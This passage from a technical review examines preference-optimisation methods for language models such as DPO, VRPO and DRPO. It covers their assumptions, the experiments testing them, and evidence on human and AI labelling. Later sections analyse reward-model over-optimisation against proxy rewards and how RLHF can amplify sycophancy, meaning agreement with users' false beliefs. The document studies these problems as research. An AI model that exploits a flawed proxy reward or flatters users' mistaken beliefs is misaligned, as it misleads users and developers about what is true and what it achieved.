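The mixture assumption fails if another model wrote the responses, because the π_ref in the formulas is then not the mixture of p⁺ and p⁻. It can also fail when annotators rate responses one at a time, because the share of preferred responses may differ between prompts. Suppose π_ref answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time and annotators mark exactly the correct answers as preferred, so the target p⁺ is always correct. Suppose also that the data contain equal numbers of preferred and other responses to this question. If the developer sets α = 0.5 because half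 the responses in the whole dataset are preferred, RDRO's loss is lowest when the policy is correct only about 25% of the time. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy is always correct.

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest estimating a separate α for each prompt. They also say α can control how far the policy moves from π_ref. But p⁺ is the limit only when α equals the true share of preferred responses, so a developer who tunes α for other reasons changes the limit.

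### Assumptions and targets

| Method | What it fits | What it still assumes | What it converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO | Logistic loss, corrected with an auxiliary preference model and fresh responses | Known π_ref; an accurate auxiliary model for lower variance | The policy for θ̄, as in ordinary training; the regularised optimum only if both main models are correct |
| DRPO | Doubly robust estimate of total preference | Correct π_ref or correct preference function; bounded weights | The policy in the class with the highest total preference, as β goes to zero |
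| IPO | Squared loss on the difference in log-ratios | Correct π_ref | The policy that maximises total preference minus the KL penalty |
| Nash learning | A game between policies, judged by a preference function | Accurate preference function for the policies that meet in training | The maximal lottery |
| Semiparametric preference optimization | A policy and an unknown increasing link | A true reward; one link for all pairs; a policy class containing the optimum; gaps of many sizes among three or more responses | The policy with the highest true reward within a KL budget |
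| DDRO | The ratio p⁻/p⁺ | π_ref is a mixture of p⁺ and p⁻ in constant proportions; a policy class containing p⁺; bounded ratios | p⁺, but without a guarantee for the stabilised version |
| RDRO | The ratio p⁺/π_ref | The same mixture, with the true share as α; a policy class containing p⁺ | p⁺ |

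## Experiments that test the theory

Researchers can't directly test whether a policy trained on human choices converges to its target, because nobody knows the true reward behind those choices. The most informative experiments therefore simulate the choices. The researcher picks a reward function, generates choices from it, trains on those choices and scores the trained policy with the original reward. When the choices come from humans, researchers usually evaluate the policy by asking another language model which response is better.

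### Film reviews with simulated preferences

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on the task of writing positive continuations of IMDb film reviews. A language model fine-tuned on such reviews wrote two continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier's score for each continuation served as the true reward. Simulated annotators then chose between the two continuations according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the preference model was correct by construction. The trained policies continued another 25,000 openings, on which the best achievable average reward was 1.

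The experiment varied the two extra ingredients that VRPO needs, an auxiliary preference model and π_ref.

| Auxiliary model and π_ref | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Both right | About 0.95 at most sampling temperatures |
| One right | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Neither right | Below 0.8 |

(The sampling temperature controls how random the output is. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower values favour the likeliest words.)

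The ordering agrees with double robustness. Under the theorem behind it, however, VRPO should have the same limit whenever at least one ingredient is right, and some of these versions fell well short of the best one. The theorem also assumes that the main reward class contains the true reward, and Ye and colleagues suspect that theirs does not. If both main models were correct, VRPO and DPO should perform about equally well in large samples. But VRPO did better, even with an auxiliary model estimated from the data, and DPO's fitted preference probabilities differed substantially from the true ones. Ye and colleagues infer that DPO's implied rewards cannot express the classifier's scores. Too little data or stopping training early would also produce a poor fit, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward class by widening it while holding everything else fixed.

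VRPO's lead over DPO is also hard to attribute to variance reduction, because the estimated auxiliary model came from DPO's fitted reward. Each of VRPO's two auxiliary terms has zero gradient when the main and auxiliary models make the same predictions. If the auxiliary model is DPO's fit to the same comparisons, both terms and the ordinary loss have zero gradient at DPO's solution, so training on VRPO's loss would not move a policy that had fully minimised DPO's loss. The improvement probably comes from something the theorem does not cover, such as incomplete optimisation or different training settings for the two fits.

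Average reward alone favours whichever policy has moved furthest from π_ref, so Ye and colleagues also compared the methods at equal KL divergence. DPO barely moved from π_ref at β = 0.1, so they also ran it at 0.05 and 0.02. VRPO at β = 0.1 still generally achieved higher reward at the same divergence. At a fixed β, even the regularised optimum would score below 1.

Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on film reviews, measuring how well DRPO's estimator recovers a known number instead of how well DRPO trains a policy. They fine-tuned a model on the reviews to serve as π_ref and trained a second policy with DPO. They sampled heavily from both and found that the second policy's total preference was 0.681. They then used DRPO's estimator to estimate this value from samples of different sizes and measured its mean squared error over 500 simulations.

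A random number between 0 and 1 served as the wrong preference function, and the base model from before fine-tuning served as the wrong π_ref. With both wrong, the error was much larger than in the other three cases and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. With only one right, a moderately large sample reduced the error substantially. With both right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

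These results are what would be expected from a consistent estimator and an inconsistent one. Random guesses average 0.5, so a direct estimate built on fresh guesses would converge to 0.5, and its squared error would never fall below 0.181², or 0.033. The correction removes that bias when π_ref is right, even though the preference function contains no information. The test does not cover the more realistic case in which both models are slightly wrong and the bias should be the product of their errors. It also evaluates only one fixed policy, whereas training a policy to maximise the estimate would favour responses whose value the estimate exaggerates.

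### Choices that follow a different curve

Kallus tested what happens when only the link function is wrong. The simulation has no text. Each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, there are ten possible responses, and π_ref gives each of them equally often. The true reward comes from a randomly chosen small neural network of the same design as the policy being trained, so the policy class contains the optimum. The simulated choices follow

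F(u) = ½ σ(4(u − s)) + ½ σ(4(u + s))

where u is the reward difference and s controls the error in the link. One can picture annotators who favour whichever response appears in one position by s units of reward, half of them favouring the left position and half the right. At s = 0 the curve is logistic. At s = 1.5, the largest value tested, small leads become almost invisible.

| Lead in true reward | Win rate at s = 0 | Win rate at s = 1.5 |
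|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 94.0% |

Under a logistic link, a lead of 2 has twice the log-odds of a lead of 1, but at s = 1.5 it has more than 11 times. DPO therefore treats large leads as far more important than small ones and uses too much of a limited KL budget on prompts with large leads.

Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated the procedure 1,000 times and compared the average true reward at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well at s = 0, but DPO got worse as s grew. The smooth-curve method did best at every s. The profiled estimator, which fits the best non-decreasing curve for each policy, earned less reward but stayed roughly level as s changed. Ranking pairs of pairs helped only when the link was slightly wrong, which is unsurprising because its practical version uses a logistic loss.

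The simulation is good evidence for the theory's account of a wrong link, since the reward, the policy class and the coverage all meet the theory's requirements. However, it uses only one sample size, 1,000, so it does not show whether the errors approach a limit as the sample grows. Part of the small decline in the robust methods comes from the data. When an option with a lead of 0.5 wins only 50.9% of the time, each comparison contains very little information about that lead, whatever the estimator.

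Kallus then tested the methods on a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. A larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the true reward for pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Kallus rescaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1 and generated choices from a similar family of curves, without the factor of 4. With a correct link, the methods performed about equally. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell, while the semiparametric methods were less affected. The ranking method, which had deteriorated in the simulation, was the most stable of the three here, and the other two were noisy.

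The experiment's design supports Kallus's advice to read these results qualitatively. Each setting had four runs, and the evaluation used 64 prompts from the training set. Training lasted 100 steps with four comparisons each, so a run used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons for gradient updates. The wrong curve is also milder than in the simulation. With a shift of 1.5, a lead of 2 would have 2.2 times the log-odds of a lead of 1, close to the logistic ratio of 2. Such a shift mostly flattens the curve, and rescaling every policy to the same KL divergence largely cancels a uniform flattening. DPO's decline may therefore be partly due to noisier labels and short training, although the other methods were trained on equally noisy labels.

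### Weak reward models and weak policies

The four-case comparison of two-stage RLHF and DPO predicts which method will perform better when only one of the two model classes is too narrow. Shi and colleagues tested this prediction with GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward. DPO ran online and used that reward model's exact choice probabilities for each pair instead of simulated votes, which removed one source of sampling noise.

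| Condition | How Shi and colleagues produced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | RLHF uses the true reward; all policy layers can change | RLHF gains an advantage as the scale of the reward rises from 0.4 to 4 |
| Weak policy | The first half of the policy's layers stays frozen | RLHF does better |
| Weak reward model | Only the last block and the output layer can change | DPO does better |
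| Both weak | Both restrictions | DPO does better |

The second and third rows agree with the theory. In the first row, both methods have the same optimum, so the gap must come from training that has not reached it. This also fits the analysis, in which online DPO's gradient differs more from the true objective's gradient as rewards grow. The theory makes no general prediction for the last row, and Shi and colleagues attribute that result to a reward model that was too weak.

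The experiment supports the direction of these effects, but the cause is less certain. Freezing layers makes a class smaller, but nobody can verify that the full GPT-2 contains the regularised optimum or that the half-frozen one does not. Shi and colleagues also trained the weak reward model on about 9,000 of the dataset's safety comparisons and do not describe relabelling these with the harmlessness model. If they kept the original labels, the reward model learned a somewhat different reward, and from a limited sample, while DPO had the exact probabilities. DPO could then do better even if the reward class were wide enough. Each condition also had only three runs.

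A separate test compared how well an ordinary reward model and DPO's implied reward recover a reward from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The ordinary reward model did better, especially with few comparisons, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one. Shi and colleagues connect this result to their theorem on sparse rewards. But the theorem's advantage requires an estimator that exploits sparsity, and the experiment used standard training. The result therefore supports the looser claim that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model does.

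For larger models, Shi and colleagues point to earlier work with the same pattern. RLHF beat DPO on Llama models when it had a perfect reward signal. DPO beat PPO in one of the original DPO experiments, where PPO's reward model was GPT-2 large trained for only three epochs. Those experiments did not control for which class was too narrow, so their results fit the theory but do not test it.

### Training against a proxy and scoring with a gold model

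Using one reward model as the truth has a longer history in research on over-optimisation, which occurs when further training against a learned reward lowers the policy's true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised responses against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

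The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. When the developer draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold reward closely follows

d(a − bd)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. This gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is d(a − b log d), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect resembled that of stopping early.

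Later experiments varied the design. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies instead of one and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs. Using the lowest proxy score for each response, or penalising disagreement between proxies, reduced over-optimisation with and without the flipped labels. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, judged quality by GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold model. They found that DPO and related algorithms deteriorate in a similar way, often before completing one pass through the data. The weak-reward experiments of Shi and colleagues (2026) also train against one reward model and score with another.

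A falling gold score proves that the learned reward is wrong about responses the policy has reached. If the learned reward were exact, lowering β could only raise the average true reward, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under the policy. But the fall does not show why the learned reward is wrong, and in these experiments it is wrong for at least three reasons at once.

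The proxies are smaller than the gold model and may be unable to reproduce it, which would make them misspecified. Gao and colleagues also had the gold model pick the higher-scoring response every time, so its choices followed a step function rather than a logistic curve. They corrected the proxy's overall scale afterwards, but a single scaling factor cannot restore the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Random label flips, as in the later experiments, also produce a non-logistic link. Misspecification is enough to create the characteristic rise and fall in true reward. In the length example, the average true reward peaked at β ≈ 0.28 and then fell, even with unlimited data.

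With finite data, the same curve can appear even when both models are correct. Suppose π_ref gives response A, with a true reward of 1, and response B, with a true reward of 0, 49.95% of the time each. It gives response C, whose true reward is also 0, 0.1% of the time. About two of 1,000 comparisons then include C, and C wins both roughly 15% of the time. Suppose these wins raise C's learned reward to 2, the highest value the reward class allows, while the learned rewards of A and B are correct. As β falls, the average true reward rises from 0.50 to a peak of 0.92 at β ≈ 0.32, then drops to 0.02 at β = 0.1, where the policy almost always gives C. More comparisons would correct C's learned reward and remove the drop.

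The comparisons use responses from the initial policy, but optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the initial policy rarely or never gives. The proxy reward model has to extrapolate to score responses outside its data. New comparisons from the trained policy would correct these scores, whereas more comparisons from the initial policy would not.

To separate these causes, an experimenter could start with a correctly specified proxy, using the gold model's architecture and labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The experimenter could then increase the number of comparisons to measure how much of the fall comes from finite data, and add comparisons from the trained policy to measure how much comes from the shift. Shrinking the proxy or changing the link would measure the effect of misspecification only after these steps. The effect of proxy size in the original curves does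 not isolate misspecification, because a small network also extrapolates differently from the same data.

### Tests on human comparisons

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains conversations with an AI assistant, each with two candidate final replies and a person's choice between them. Earlier work suggests that some of the dataset's labels are flipped, so Ye and colleagues use it as a case in which the preference model is wrong. They trained models on it with VRPO and nine other methods, then used a GPT model to compare the trained models' replies.

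VRPO beat DPO in 78% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Its narrowest lead was over Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed for flipped labels. VRPO won 64% of those comparisons at temperature 0 and 53% at temperature 1.

This version of VRPO replaces the logistic loss with the hinge loss, which penalises a record only if the winner leads by less than a fixed margin. For a single pair, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the majority's choice leads by exactly that margin, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. VRPO and ordinary DPO therefore had different limits here, so the more relevant comparison is with DPO trained on the hinge loss. VRPO won 81% to 84% of comparisons with hinge-loss DPO. Hinge-loss DPO won only 40% to 46% against ordinary DPO, so the change of loss does not explain VRPO's success.

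Ye and colleagues attribute VRPO's results to variance reduction. Another explanation is that VRPO learns from its auxiliary model, a more flexible preference model, through that model's preference predictions on fresh responses. These predictions don't change VRPO's limit if π_ref is exactly right. But Xu and colleagues note that the original fine-tuned model for this dataset is unavailable, and both groups trained a substitute. With an approximate π_ref, VRPO's limit shifts towards the responses that the auxiliary model scores higher. This shift could be an improvement, but not the one the theorem establishes. Training a policy on the auxiliary model's labels alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

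Both groups also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one from the fine-tuned model that training started from. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour longer replies.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 92.95% | 93.79% |
| Dr. DPO | 92.16% | 90.93% |
| rDPO | 86.89% | 85.71% |
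| DRPO | 86.38% | 84.84% |
| cDPO | 85.05% | 84.28% |
| DPO | 83.90% | 84.09% |
| IPO | 78.29% | 78.88% |
| ORPO | 75.92% | 53.91% |

VRPO's lead over Dr. DPO is 0.8 percentage points after the adjustment. With 805 prompts in the benchmark, a win rate near 93% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the two are practically tied. DRPO is nearly six points behind Dr. DPO and level with rDPO and cDPO, which also allow for flipped labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would improve with a preference function that accounts for such labels.

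In head-to-head comparisons on the Helpful and Harmless prompts, DRPO performed best when it used a general preference function, which can represent cyclic preferences. With a Bradley–Terry preference function, it beat PPO 57% of the time and was about equal to DPO. This fits the theory, in which a better preference function reduces the bias when π_ref is imperfect.

DRPO did better on summaries of Reddit posts, where it substantially outperformed PPO and DPO with either preference function. Here π_ref is wrong in a known way, because both groups used a public model that had been fine-tuned on a filtered part of the data. The Bradley–Terry version of DRPO also beat all seven other methods that Xu and colleagues tried, with win rates from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. VRPO beat DPO on these summaries too, but by less than on the conversations, as expected from a method whose main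 guarantee assumes a known π_ref.

IPO and DRPO have the same target, so with a correct π_ref, unlimited data, exact optimisation and the same effective β, they would converge to the same policy and split their comparisons evenly. DRPO's 98.5% win rate against IPO must therefore come from the wrong π_ref, the finite sample, the tuning or the optimisation. Since these factors can produce such a large gap between methods with the same target, a win rate of 60% or 80% between methods with different targets is weak evidence about which target is better.

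### What an AI judge's win rate measures

A win rate estimates how often a judge prefers one policy's responses to another's. It is a reasonable way to choose between two finished models if the judge agrees with the people the model will serve. However, it has three weaknesses as evidence about consistency.

The judge, GPT-4, does not have the same preferences as p*, so a policy that had converged exactly to the target defined by human choices could lose to one that GPT-4 happened to prefer. Adjusting for length raises ORPO's win rate from 54% to 76% for the same replies, which shows how much the result can depend on the judge's biases.

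A policy can also achieve a higher win rate by deviating from the regularised optimum. Suppose π_ref gives two responses equally often, the better one has a true reward 2 higher, and β = 1. The regularised optimum gives the better response 88.1% of the time, while a method that wrongly estimates the reward gap as 4 gives it 98.2% of the time. A judge who always recognises the better response, and tosses a coin when both policies give the same one, prefers the mistaken method in 55% of comparisons. Its responses are better on average, but the method is inconsistent for the regularised optimum.

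The reported win rates on human data compare methods at a single sample size. At that size, a method whose regret never falls below some positive level can easily beat a consistent method that needs more data. To detect such a limit, an experimenter would have to train on increasing numbers of comparisons and check whether the gap to a known optimum keeps shrinking. The experiment could use an AI judge if the judge labelled the training comparisons as well as the final evaluation comparisons. The judge's preference function would then be the true p*, and the experimenter could find the highest total preference that any policy could reach by querying the judge repeatedly on a small set of responses.

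## Whether human labels and deployed models bear out the assumptions

Psychologists and voting theorists have found that some kinds of human choice clearly depart from the Bradley–Terry model. There is much less evidence about choices between two answers to the same prompt, which are what a reward model learns from.

### Cycles in human choices

Ye and colleagues write that experiments consistently show human preferences to be intransitive, meaning they can form cycles. The experiments they cite include ones by Kenneth May (1954) and Amos Tversky (1969).

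May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

X is better than Y on two of the three qualities, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that X should beat Z about 95% of the time, but X won only 47% of the time.

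Pooling the students' answers can produce such a cycle even if every student is consistent, but 17 of the students gave cyclic answers individually, all in the same direction. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model will sometimes give cyclic answers by chance, but the two directions are equally likely whatever that person's rewards are, because the log-odds add up to zero around the loop. The probability that 17 chance cycles all go the same way is about 1 in 65,000. May's data therefore count against the model even if each student had different rewards.

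Tversky looked for cycles in individuals' repeated choices. He used five gambles, whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw each chance as a shaded sector of a wheel, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart, but the prizes were easy to compare. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of cycles in a first session, and each made every choice 20 times. Most tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the two extremes, which completes a cycle. The experiment shows that cycles can be systematic, but not how common they are, because he selected the participants for signs of them.

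Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute the usual reading of such data in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They reanalysed Tversky's results and those of more than 20 other studies, and found that many are compatible with a person whose ranking is consistent at every moment but varies from one trial to the next. This supports people's rationality more than it supports the Bradley–Terry model, because a reward model is fitted to choice probabilities, and a mixture of consistent rankings can produce probabilities that violate Bradley–Terry, just as a pool of differing annotators can.

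### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The largest tests on language-model data use votes from Chatbot Arena. Xing found a cyclic component in 15,001 non-tied votes on 74 pairs of models, and sampling noise alone would rarely produce one as large (p = 0.008).

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to find where the log-odds fail to add up. They expected failures between closely related models, because two versions of one model give similar answers and voters compare them on the few details that differ. The better version should then win more often than its overall score implies. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%.

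To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference in scores by a factor that depends on how the two models are related. A factor of 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. As a simpler check, they compared the log-odds from direct votes between two models with the log-odds implied by the models' results against shared opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the slope of this relation should be 1.

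| Relation between the models | Factor, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Factor, 2025 votes | Slope of direct on implied log-odds, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 (reference) | | 1 (reference) | 0.99 |
| Same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Different sizes, same generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

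The 2025 data contain 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. In that release, the three factors jointly differ from 1, but each one alone is uncertain.

A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%. This distortion is modest, and it cannot create a cycle among majorities because the model with the higher score still wins most votes. Variation in attention can reverse a Bradley–Terry ranking, but in the earlier example of such a reversal, attention varied tenfold between pairs. A simple attention account also predicts the opposite effect. If voters struggled to tell near-copies apart, their votes would be closer to even, but the decisive votes are more lopsided. Voters do call more ties between versions of one model (44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models), and counting each tie as half a win lowers the factor from 1.37 to 1.19.

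Bakshi and colleagues found that more general preference models, which can represent cycles, predicted held-out votes almost no better than the Bradley–Terry model. A correction with four to six parameters did better than both Bradley–Terry and models with hundreds of parameters, mostly because it predicts ties. The leaderboard order barely changed.

These results are all about models, while a reward model scores a single answer to a given prompt. Averaging over prompts can break the Bradley–Terry form even when it holds exactly on each one. Suppose that on half of all prompts, model A's answers have a reward 3 higher than model B's, and B's have a reward 3 higher than model C's, while the three models are equally good on the rest. Overall, A then beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 88% of the time, but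 the true figure is 75%. Bakshi and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that reward models face the same problem. This problem would matter most for datasets that mix pairs sampled from one model with pairs from different models. If every pair came from one model and had the same factor, the factor would only rescale the reward.

### Disagreement and label noise

Researchers have no comparable measurement of how often people's choices between answers form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Most preference datasets contain only isolated pairs, which cannot form a cycle.

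The evidence on label noise is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same choice on repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One response slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| One response much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
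| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If each participant chose at random with fixed probabilities, 68% agreement would mean picking the usual favourite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reward gap of 1.4 gives that choice probability. The calculation may overstate the noise, because participants could also answer that the responses were about the same, and switching to or from that answer would count as a change.

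The Bradley–Terry model allows for such inconsistency and predicts more of it when the reward gap is smaller. The table is consistent with this prediction, although with so few comparisons the difference between its first two rows could be due to chance.

Noise and disagreement also depend on the kind of question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of public reward models, compares ways of labelling preference data. Labels from people alone reached 81% agreement on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Labels from language models alone reached 75% and 63%. A procedure that combined the two, and gave the language models relevant examples of human labels, reached 93% and 84%. Low agreement on subjective questions may reflect real differences in taste, which better labelling would not remove.

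Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems keep only the majority label for each pair. This discards the information that could distinguish between these explanations.

### What a 10% flip rate would prove

Ye and colleagues argue that Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset violates the Bradley–Terry model because some of its labels are flipped. Their evidence comes from two earlier papers whose training methods assume that some share of labels is flipped. Both papers report the best results on this dataset when the assumed share is 10%.

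This evidence is indirect because the papers measured how well the trained policies performed, not how many labels were wrong. Assuming a flip rate can also improve training even when every label is right. For example, conservative DPO with a 10% flip rate treats each recorded choice as 90% likely to be correct. With one label per pair, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Under conservative DPO, the loss for a pair is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2. This limit reduces overfitting, so a 10% flip rate could work best even in a dataset with no flipped labels.

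A more direct test would collect many labels for pairs in which one answer is obviously better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, almost no labels should favour the worse answer. If labels were flipped at a constant rate of 10%, about 10% would still favour it, and two labels for the same pair would agree at most 82% of the time. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are too few to distinguish these cases, since even the strong preferences have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

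People could still have a true reward even if one label in ten were flipped. As we saw with button errors, when labels flip at a constant rate, the recorded choices still depend only on the reward difference, so only the link is wrong. Methods that correct for flips assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds for the labels before they are flipped. If such a method works because it has the right flip rate, its success is evidence for an underlying reward and against a logistic link in the recorded labels, but it is not evidence of cycles.

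The cause of the flips would still be unclear. The recorded choices look the same whether every annotator presses the wrong button 10% of the time or 10% of annotators have exactly the opposite rewards. In the second case, correcting for "noise" removes the preferences of a minority.

### Cycles in AI labels

Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons, and the labelling model's preferences then replace p*. These labels are cheap enough to collect for every pair in a set of answers, so researchers have measured cycles in them directly. On long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o on Nectar, a dataset with several answers per prompt, when the judge's score is the average over its whole probability distribution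 rather than a single output.

A cycle rate is hard to interpret without knowing how random the judge is. If a judge tossed a coin for each pair of equally good answers, 25% of triples would be cyclic. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model would produce cycles in 12.7% of triples if the answers had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and in 2.8% if the rewards were 4, 2 and 0. The reported rates are all within the range that a judge following the model could produce with one random label per pair. They are evidence against the model only to the extent that the judge would repeat the same cycles if asked again.

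Some cycles probably do repeat. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that language-model judges tend to produce them when neighbouring answers are too similar in quality to tell apart reliably, or when the answers have different strengths, such as rigour in one and vivid writing in another, much like May's marriage partners. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several rankings predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking, and rejects the single ranking for nearly all the models and datasets tested. A language model sampled repeatedly can therefore behave like a group of annotators who disagree.

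Bakshi and colleagues also tested a stronger assumption by having four language-model judges choose among three answers. The Plackett–Luce model, used to train on rankings of several responses, assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original, shifting the log-odds between the original two answers by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) with choices pooled across prompts. Within individual prompts, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the judges.

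### Whether reward models express what people value

The second assumption is that some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward. If people value correct answers, the reward model has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, is a useful case because researchers can check the facts independently.

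Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can increase it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the two groups under π_ref, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) within each group. From the closed form of the trained policy, the share of agreeing responses changes by

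p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Shapira and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If π_ref almost never agrees with the false belief, p₁ is close to zero and training changes little, at least when β is not too small.

For example, suppose π_ref agrees with the user 20% of the time, and annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is only 0.2, but at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2), so the trained policy agrees 65% of the time.

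Both assumptions hold in this example, and the policy converges to the regularised optimum for what annotators prefer. Sycophancy alone is therefore not a sign of misspecification. The consistency theorem guarantees convergence to the reward behind the labels, which may not be the reward a developer wants.

#### From comparisons to a reward gap

When training pressure is weak (β is large), the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the preference model is correct, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when annotators prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 10% beat them only 1% of the time, agreeing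 responses win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.095 lower than that of corrections.

The average is a poor predictor when training is stronger. In the same example, the policy becomes more sycophantic once β falls below about 10, because it can favour typical agreeing responses and avoid the very bad ones.

If the preference model is wrong, the average log-odds and the learned reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses, A and B, and two corrections, C and D. The reference policy produces A 10% of the time, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%.

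| Comparison | Share preferring the agreeing response |
|---|---|
| A with C | 41.4% |
| A with D | 12.6% |
| B with C | 35.6% |
| B with D | 98.0% |

The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, almost entirely because B beats D so decisively. Yet the reward fitted to unlimited data is 0.066 lower for agreeing responses. This is because the fit matches overall win rates rather than average log-odds, as the win-rate equation shows, and agreeing responses win only 48% of the comparisons in the table when each is weighted by how often it occurs. Changing the link function would not repair the fit, because the full set of preferences also contains a cycle: people prefer B to D, D to C and C to B.

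The error favours correction in this case, but it would favour agreement if the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" were swapped, so misspecification can either cause sycophancy or prevent it.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign is right if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the fitting error. This condition is demanding. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the condition holds only when the average log-odds exceed 0.33, which corresponds to a win rate of 58%.

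#### Measurements on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree and 64 when told to correct. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

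The sign of this gap predicted the effect of optimisation. The researchers drew several responses from a separate fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the other prompts. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

These results support the second half of the mechanism, that a reward gap affects behaviour, but they don't establish what causes the gap. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may also differ in tone or confidence, and the researchers did not control for length. The reward models may have learned a real preference for agreement from their annotators, they may be unable to distinguish true answers from false ones, or their training data may have included too few prompts of this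 kind. The share of prompts with a gap was similar for all three reward models, which is some evidence against a simple lack of capacity, but the models differ in training data as well as size.

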